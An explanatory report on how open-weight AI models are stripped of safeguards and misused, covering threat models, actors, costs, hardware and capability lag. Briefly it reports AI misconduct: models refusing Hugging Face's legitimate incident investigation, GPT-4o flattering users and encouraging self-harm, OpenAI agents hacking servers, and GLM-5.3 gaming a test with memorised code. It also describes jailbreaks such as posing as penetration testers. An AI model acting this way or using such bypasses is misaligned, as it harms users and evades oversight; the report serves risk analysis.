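# Undisclosed misuse of AI models whose safeguards have been removed: access, prevalence, risk and detection

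## What is undisclosed misuse of an AI model without safeguards?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights of their models, known as closed models, on servers that they or a licensed host control, and let the public send requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

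Developers usually add safeguards against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has changed so that it no longer refuses them. Undisclosed misuse is harmful use that the user conceals and that no provider, victim or authority has reported as AI misuse. It can also happen on a closed service, but a person who runs an uncensored model at home has no provider, which is the party best placed to notice misuse.

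### Open-weight and closed models

Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has about 117 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and fits on a single data-centre graphics chip. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

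The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes seven levels of access to AI models, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to releases that include the training data and code with no restrictions. Most models that people call open source fall short of the last level because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or code. This matters little for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and modify the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the public release of the weights as the critical threshold. After that, the developer can no longer update a filter, cut off a customer or shut the model down.

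Open weights also have many legitimate uses. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who need to study a model directly, small developers who adapt one to a minority language, and users who want to keep sensitive data on their own machines. CBS News (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. However, the privacy that protects a clinic's patient notes also hides a fraudster's drafts.

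### The layers of safeguards, and what survives a download

The safeguards on a current closed model come in three layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists them as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with threat disruption.

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's weights using examples and human feedback until the model tends to decline harmful requests. This training is imperfect. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor.

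Filters are programs separate from the main model's weights, often AI models themselves, that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs several at once, each for a particular kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If one flags a likely attempt to produce spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether.

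Account monitoring covers more than a single conversation. Anthropic summarises many interactions to find behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate, and compares unusual spikes in activity with an account's typical pattern. It can then warn the user or close the account, and it also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more readily for accounts it judges higher risk, which is possible only because people use the model through accounts.

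Users who download a model and run it themselves are beyond the reach of the developer's filters and account monitoring. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any filter that a developer ships with the weights. There is also no central place to check customers' identities, watch for abuse or enforce a usage policy. Organisations that run an open-weight model for their staff can rebuild these protections, and OpenAI says that some will need to. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), argues that risk depends on the deployment and its controls, not on openness alone. That is fair for a company with a security team, but a fraud group has no reason to add controls that would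 block fraud.

This leaves refusal training, which people who hold the weights can undo. Bengio and colleagues consider open-weight safeguards weaker mainly because attackers can work directly on the model, where no provider can watch or intervene. They add that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to do this. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person's modified version can spread to many others once it is shared, so one skilled person may equip many users who lack the skill themselves.

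### Why nobody can recall a release

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025 that show the difference. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. In August, it released gpt-oss-120b, which users came to download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If that model had shown the same faults, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the downloaded copies.

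Bengio and colleagues still consider removing a model from a hosting platform a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Removal does not affect copies that people have stored or uploaded elsewhere, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can always open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release. Safety tests before an open release therefore have to anticipate modifications that nobody has made yet.

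### Willingness and ability

Removing refusals makes a model willing. It adds no knowledge, and a model that answers everything may still answer badly.

Developers have often reported how frequently an open-weight model refuses unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that these figures describe the released version, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. So before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained private versions of it to be as harmful as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and tested those. OpenAI reports that even with its own training tools, these versions did not reach the level its internal rules call "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered version without any such training.

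The result is only partly reassuring, and it covers just one model from August 2025. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model of the time on a test of tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Closed models have since become more capable, and in September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. An uncensored model with that level of ability would be very different from the one the researchers tested.

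How much a model's ability matters depends on the task. Writing a convincing fake letter from a bank takes about as much skill as writing a genuine one, and according to the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, alterations can weaken a model's protections without reducing its performance on tasks. A fraudster may therefore mostly need a model that is willing to help, while a difficult cyberattack also requires a capable one. In both cases, the relevant measure is uplift, the gain in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using the model. Marginal risk is the further question of whether that gain exceeds what other tools already offer.

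### Hidden, undetected and unrecognised use

A case of misuse can go unrecorded in several ways, which need separate names because different people could fix each one.

Users can hide their use of a model by registering under a false name, running the model offline or never mentioning it. Concealment can fail, for example when police seize the computer.

Use is undetected when nobody else notices it, whether or not the user meant to hide it. For example, someone who runs a model at home because it is cheaper leaves a provider nothing to review.

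In other cases, somebody detects the misuse but doesn't recognise that AI was involved. A victim reports a fraud, the bank refunds the money, and the police open a file that doesn't mention a language model because nothing in the message pointed to one. Providers of closed models can attach watermarks or other markers that record where content came from. Tse and colleagues explain that people can run open-weight models locally without any such marking, and can strip out markers built into the weights. Programs that try to recognise AI-generated content without a marker have limited success, according to Bengio and colleagues. Frauds in which nobody recognises the AI probably outnumber frauds that nobody detects, since most people eventually notice missing money.

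A case's detection probability is the chance that it enters the record. It is the product of three chances: that someone notices the harm, that someone recognises AI's role in it, and that someone records that role. In a hypothetical example, if victims notice 80% of scams, investigators recognise AI in 5% of those, and half of the recognised cases are recorded, the record holds 2% of the cases (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5), even though victims noticed most of the scams.

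A documented case is, by definition, no longer undisclosed, so every published example is one where concealment failed. Concealment tends to fail where a provider monitors use. In September 2026, news came out that Claude had been used in ways that could support work on biological weapons. CBS News pointed out that this was discovered partly because Anthropic oversees a closed system.

### What a threat model contains

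A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm, by what means and steps, and where others could notice or stop them. Zhang describes threat modelling as working out the pathways along which a threat becomes harm. For AI misuse, a threat model must specify the actor, their aim, their form of access to a model, the steps they take, the resulting harm, and the points at which someone else could observe the activity.

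Analysts often describe the actor only vaguely. Zhang proposes describing actors by their technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon, and wants developers to set these assumptions before they test a model. A test with novices is weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do. Tse and colleagues add the setting in which the model runs and how well society can absorb the harm. For example, a bank that delays suspicious transfers reduces the damage from scams, even if the model stays the same.

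### One fraud group, two ways of working

Suppose five people want to trick pensioners into sending them money, using messages that seem to come from a bank. They can install software but cannot modify a model themselves. First they use a hosted chatbot. Later they download an uncensored model and run it on their own computer.

| Step | On a hosted service | On the group's own computer |
|---|---|---|
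| Getting access | The provider sees a sign-up and a connection, and may block a fraudulent account | The sharing platform sees one download among many, or nothing if an acquaintance passes on a copy |
| Asking for a message | The model may refuse, and a filter may flag the request | Only the group sees the request |
| Producing hundreds of variants | The provider may notice a spike, or a pattern across accounts | Only the group sees the output |
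| Sending them | Email and phone companies may notice bulk messages | The same companies may notice the same thing |
| A victim replies and pays | The victim, a relative or a bank may notice | The same people may notice |
| Investigation | Police can ask the provider for records, if they suspect AI and know which provider to ask | Police have to find the computer |

On the hosted service, people outside the group have several chances to intervene before any pensioner receives a message. With the downloaded model, their first chance comes when the group sends the messages, and the companies that carry them see a scam but no sign of how the group wrote it.

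Each entry in the hosted column includes "may" because a provider's safeguards can fail. A fraudulent message about a blocked bank card closely resembles a real one, and Bengio and colleagues list splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces among the established jailbreaks. Providers are improving their safeguards, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than its predecessor when users ask it to help commit fraud while it carries out tasks for them. But a group that loses its account can switch to the downloaded model, a move known as displacement. The pensioners would then keep receiving messages, even though the provider's records would show the problem as solved.

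### Closed models sold as "uncensored"

Sellers often use the word "uncensored" for something else, namely access to a closed model that somebody has tricked, stolen or resold.

Tricking a closed model, known as jailbreaking, remains common. One initiative cited by Bengio and colleagues collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But the requests still pass through the provider's service, so the provider can notice them, repair the weakness and close the account. Much the same is true of resold access, except that the provider sees the account of the reseller, or of a customer whose password the reseller has stolen, and may not know who is using the model.

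Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards without the developer seeing, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can, and the stolen model would probably be more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Buyers of "uncensored" chatbots, and researchers who count the advertisements for them, may be unable to tell which of these products is behind a given chatbot.

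## Who uses such models, and who would hide it?

Most people who run uncensored models probably want adult fiction, private conversation or a tool that refuses less often. Fraudsters, extremists and abusers can download the same files. The models run on people's own computers, and WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that developers cannot see what users ask them. Nobody therefore has a reliable count of either group.

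### What people make the models for

The best available substitute for data on who uses these models is what their makers say about them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and searched their tags and descriptions for stated purposes.

| Stated purpose | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
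| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 2,915 models have more than one purpose. Lin and colleagues call all ten categories malicious, which seems too broad, since sexual stories about adults and questions about anatomy are legal in many countries. But they found that some of the role-play involves child sexual abuse, so the entertainment categories aren't all harmless. Their definition of an uncensored model also includes some models whose developers never added safeguards.

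The table counts model files rather than the people who use them. About three quarters of the models are copies of others, compressed to fit on smaller machines, so a popular role-play model with ten compressed copies would count eleven times. People can also use a model for something other than its stated purpose, such as writing a threatening letter with a model made for horror stories.

Lin and colleagues found 229 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models. Most run on the user's own computer for benign purposes. The researchers classed 14 as malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Adolf Hitler. Of 52 websites built on uncensored models, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code.

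### Lawful reasons to use one

Some people turn to models without safeguards because mainstream chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests. Others object to the restrictions on principle. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards told NPR, the American broadcaster that produced the WXXI News report, that a few companies decide what is acceptable and so create "a stifling intellectual climate".

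Security testers have a more practical reason, since they need to imitate attackers and many models refuse to help. SC Media reported in 2026 on a company that sells hosted access to uncensored models for this work. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it would have trouble telling a tester from an attacker. Tse and colleagues add that red teams, who attack a system to test it, can work more realistically with the public tools that adversaries use. Police may also use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks, according to a researcher NPR interviewed.

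After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed models refused to help the company investigate because they mistook the work for an attack, so it turned to Chinese open-weight models. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, gives this example in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) to argue that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful. But the example supports open weights more than it supports removing safeguards, since his account does not mention anyone modifying the models.

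*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article about a safety benchmark run by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, lists cost, privacy, regulatory compliance, control and sovereignty as reasons organisations choose open models. A hospital can get all of these from an open model without removing its refusals. The case for an uncensored model rests on the narrower group of tasks that refusals obstruct, such as fiction, security testing and some safety research.

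Still, there are probably enough lawful users to make the harmful ones hard to pick out. Suppose one user in a thousand intends serious harm, all of those users work offline, and half of the harmless users do too. Among 100,000 users, 100 harmful and 49,950 harmless ones would work offline. Suspecting someone only because they run an uncensored model offline would therefore be wrong about 99.8% of the time.

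### Four levels of skill and resources

Intentions aside, users differ in what they can do with a set of weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They rely on ready-made software, published jailbreaks and other off-the-shelf ways around safeguards.
- Skilled developers have a single machine suitable for AI work, and use public tools to train a model further or edit it.
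- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a model fully and to build agents around it, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between these types more important than any one of them, since ordinary users can run models that a professional team or well-resourced actor has modified and published. Far more people can therefore use a modified model than can modify one. The publisher doesn't need to share the users' aims. For example, a criminal could download and misuse a model that someone altered to write better crime novels.

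Tse and colleagues may overstate the skill required. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior data scientist and can now be done on a cheap laptop. If he is right, a skilled developer, or even an ordinary user with the right tool, can do what Tse and colleagues assign to a professional team.

The largest models need far more computing power than a home user has. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. *Guardrails Under Test* treats the hardware requirement as a logistical obstacle, which would disappear if someone with enough hardware ran an uncensored version as a paid service from a permissive country. Ordinary users could then use a very capable model, but the operator could see their requests.

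### Choosing between a hosted service and a local model

That possibility already exists with smaller models. Фокус's *ШІ-моделі без цензури*, a Ukrainian translation of an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes hosted services that take cryptocurrency, claim to keep no logs and advertise how rarely they refuse.

| | Mainstream hosted chatbot | Hosted uncensored service | Uncensored model on own computer |
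|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Usually the best | Depends on the model behind it | Limited by the computer, and sometimes damaged by the modification |
| Cost | Free or a subscription | Often credits or a subscription | Free download, but the user supplies the machine |
| Effort | Little, unless the model refuses | Little | Some installation and upkeep |
| Exposure | The provider can see requests | The operator can see requests, whatever it promises | Others need access to the computer |

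A local model is worth the trouble roughly when p × L > Q + C, where p is the chance that a provider exposes the user, L is what the user would then lose, Q is the value of the hosted model's better answers, and C is the extra cost and effort of running a model locally. A spammer with a 20% chance of losing a $20 account has an expected loss of $4, which hardly justifies an afternoon of installing software. For someone who would face ten years in prison, a 1% chance of exposure is an expected loss of more than a month in prison. These numbers are invented, and real users act on their own estimates of the risk, which may be far off.

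Q also depends on whether the hosted model answers at all. If it refuses and the user cannot get around the refusal, its higher quality is no use to them.

### Who would accept a weaker model?

Hackers often have good reason to want the stronger model. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a small group of unsophisticated hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. The case came to light in February 2026. The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI could see what they typed, so the hackers either thought the better models were worth that risk or didn't think about it.

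Fraudsters can manage with a modest model, and they lose little when a provider closes an account. So many may stay on hosted services until repeated closures make moving worthwhile, which is the displacement described earlier.

For people who produce child sexual abuse material, a mediocre local model is more useful than a better one that refuses their requests. Mainstream services try to block such requests, and their records could become evidence, since making or possessing the material is a serious crime in many countries. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) links partially or fully open models to a major surge in this material online.

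Someone planning a terrorist attack has just as much to fear from exposure. *Guardrails Under Test* calls an uncensored model on private hardware close to an ideal terrorist technology. However, the article also says that removing safeguards can degrade a model. This loss of quality should matter more to a plotter, who may not recognise a confident wrong answer, than to an abuser, who can see whether an image is good enough.

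Whether states would use local models or closed ones is harder to predict, and they could easily use both. An intelligence service has its own computers and staff, so it can run a model locally at relatively little cost, and it has an obvious reason not to send its plans to a foreign company. For a difficult cyberattack, it may still want the best closed model, which it can access by opening accounts under false names.

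### Why most stay silent and some advertise

A person running a model locally at home generally has no duty to tell anyone what they asked it, so misuse goes undisclosed by default, even when the offender never thought about secrecy.

People who deliberately hide their use of these models have different reasons. Criminals fear prosecution. Extremist groups and states also want to protect a planned operation, and a state may want to deny it afterwards. Many lawful users would be embarrassed, and security testers may owe their clients confidentiality.

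Businesses also have commercial reasons for concealment. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 websites used models in ways their licences did not permit. One adult role-play service, with more than 14,000 active users, had renamed its models, apparently to stop customers from learning that the models were freely available. Concealment is therefore common among people who may have done nothing worse than break a licence.

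Some offenders give up secrecy to attract customers or followers. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Of these, 20 promoted applications, as part of a wider trade in criminal AI services. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a local alternative to the paid products, which may improve their standing on the forum but brings no obvious income.

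Ideological and financial motives can also overlap. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism found that a self-identified Nazi had removed a model's safeguards and republished it as a chatbot priced at $14.88, a number with neo-Nazi significance. The founder of the Base, a neo-Nazi group that Canada lists as a terrorist organisation, recommended an uncensored model to his followers on social media. He said it would answer questions that were "potentially criminal in nature", but told them not to use it for that. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* found little engagement with the posts and no evidence of what, if anything, followers had generated.

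Advertisements are therefore a poor guide to the rest of the population. They reveal people who need an audience, but they reveal little about what buyers do in private or about people who never needed a seller.

### Extremist interest

Much of the recent attention to extremists comes from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports. In April 2026 it let members of Congress question uncensored models about attacks and explosives, and NCITE (2026) reports that the models gave detailed answers. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a related comparison in which NCITE researchers asked a model with safeguards and an uncensored one for a plan to attack the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary and harm as many people as possible. The model with safeguards refused, and the uncensored one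 gave step-by-step instructions.

At a second event in September, NCITE showed lawmakers how such models could radicalise users, find resources, propose targets, write propaganda and predict the outcome of an attack. One congressional staffer obtained a plan, then asked the chatbot whether to go through with it, and the answer was yes. Samuel Hunter, who co-leads the research, told NPR that he worries most about this kind of encouragement, especially for someone with no other social contact.

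These demonstrations show that the models will comply with harmful requests. They are much weaker evidence about extremists, because researchers, politicians and their staff wrote the prompts, and a detailed plan can still be a bad one. NCITE's statement that nobody, including the police, can trace local use is too strong, because a seized computer may still hold saved conversations.

In NCITE's *Examining the Malign Use of AI*, Elson, Hunter and colleagues (2025) compared ten real cases and concluded that generative AI had sharply lowered the barriers to propaganda, social engineering and making weapons. But the cases cover many kinds of AI, from chatbots to AI-assisted weapons, and ten selected cases cannot show how common any use is. In a later project plan, NCITE proposes to examine whether people who ask AI for ideas pose different risks from those who use it to gather information or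 plan, and lists this as an expected result.

Direct evidence of extremists using uncensored models is scarce. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives, though the user may have been boasting. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models for its latest report and found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used them, apart from one extremist chatbot.

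Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Sceptics cited in *Guardrails Under Test* argue that generative AI makes terrorists somewhat more efficient without transforming what they do, and that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. The article accepts most of this but argues that an uncensored local model fits that description well. It also concedes that research in this area has shown much more about what is technically possible than about what terrorists are likely to adopt. GNET considers extremists increasingly skilled but significantly behind cybercriminals in their use of AI. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) calls for safety work that better reflects how these actors use AI in practice.

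The disagreement is hard to settle because slow adoption and successful concealment would both produce few known cases. Prosecutions will provide some evidence, but, as *Guardrails Under Test* notes, they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge.

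## How easily can someone get a capable model without safeguards?

A lack of skill, money or computing power can keep someone from getting a capable model without safeguards, and so can the limits of open-weight models. In late 2026, a lack of skill or money stops very few people. Home computers still can't run the largest models, and the best open-weight models remain several months behind the best closed ones.

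### Skill

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice tested how hard it is to get past a model's refusals. The Financial Times article, reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reports that the newspaper removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

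The tests are good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, but weak evidence that the altered models are dangerous, because Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and an answer about a poison can be wrong. The choice of models doesn't seem to explain why removal was easy. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI managed to tamper with all 21 popular open-weight models it tested.

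Most users don't have to alter a model themselves, because very capable uncensored models are already available to download. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and several developers published altered versions within days (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

People who don't want to install anything can pay for access to a model without safeguards. By September a start-up had made its own uncensored version of GLM-5.3 and was selling access over the internet, without offering the weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). An ordinary user can therefore use one of the strongest open-weight models, uncensored, without owning a server, though not in private.

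Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards seems to reduce its quality only slightly. When Anthropic altered a copy for testing, the copy's refusal rate on two of three sets of harmful requests fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%. Kumari reports that its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same.

### Models that refuse little to begin with

Some open-weight models refused few requests even before anyone removed their safeguards. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

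GLM-5.2 does have some safeguards. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave it 30 cyber requests with openly malicious purposes, it refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when a request isn't overtly malicious. A hacker who doesn't reveal a malicious purpose would therefore have little need for a version with the safeguards removed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

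GLM-5.3 refuses direct malicious requests, but its safeguards are fairly easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in the comparison. Still, government testers have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese open-weight models.

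### Money

The weights are free, so the expense is in running them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) priced a long attempt to take over a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The attempt costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

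Working exploits are also cheap by the standards of professional crime. An Anthropic researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known software flaws. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. Harder exploits cost more. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to attack flaws in the Firefox browser for which fixes were public but had not yet reached users. This produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

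The $20.40 is what Z.ai charges on its own service, but someone who wants to keep the requests private has to own or rent the hardware. The Flash version has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on four data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour (a rough assumption) and the work still takes eight hours, the same exploit costs $96. Paying almost five times as much would matter to a spammer who runs a model all day, but it would hardly deter someone planning one serious crime.

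### Hardware

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of a laptop that can run OpenAI's smaller open-weight model. Compressed to half a byte each, usually with some loss of quality, they still take up about 375 gigabytes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips.

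Ordinary users must therefore either run a small model privately or use a large one on someone else's server. A skilled developer with one good machine can run a mid-sized model and rent a server for a day when a job needs it, though the rental company will have a record of the account and payment. Professional teams can afford to keep the largest models running and offer them to others. For a state or a large criminal enterprise, the hardware is a minor expense.

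Models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If that still holds, a good gaming computer in late 2027 could run a model as strong as today's best closed ones. I expect the pattern to hold better for answering exam questions than for carrying out a day-long attack on a network.

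### How far behind are open-weight models?

Capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models on a given kind of task. In July 2026, AISI measured it for hacking with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and finding software flaws, ranging from beginner level to work for people with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second used simulated company networks, where a model starts with limited access and has to work its way through the network. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

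On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. This held at all four levels of difficulty, although the top level has only eight tasks. On The Last Ones, a test network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

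Stronger open-weight models followed within weeks. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

GLM-5.3 then came close to the closed models on one important skill, building exploits. On a public test targeting part of Google's Chrome browser, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 does less well at long attacks. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks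 in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may also come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model used code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This would help less against private software the model has never seen. Irregular observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between them and GLM-5.3.

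A working exploit is also only one part of an attack. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that someone who can exploit a browser still has to get victims to visit a malicious website. Lambert had argued that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would speed up existing trouble rather than create a new kind of risk. After a wave of serious software flaws emerged in October, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous.

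### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have measured the lag differently. At Epoch AI, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index that combines many tests of general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a similar index for hacking. Lyptus Research compared models by how long a human would take to do the tasks they can complete, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI has its own tests, which CAISI (2026) also used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used public scores from a testing company.

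| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | April | Several | Cyber | 5.7 |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May | Best since January | General | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
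| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, in Kumari | September | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |
| Lee and Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The choice of tests probably has the largest effect on the measured gap between open and closed models. On a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may make the gap look smaller than it is. CAISI and Epoch AI also combine different cyber tests, which could explain why they disagree about GLM-5.3.

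Test results also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, could handle tasks that take humans about 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when limited to ten million. A comparison with a low token limit may miss what a patient attacker could do with either model.

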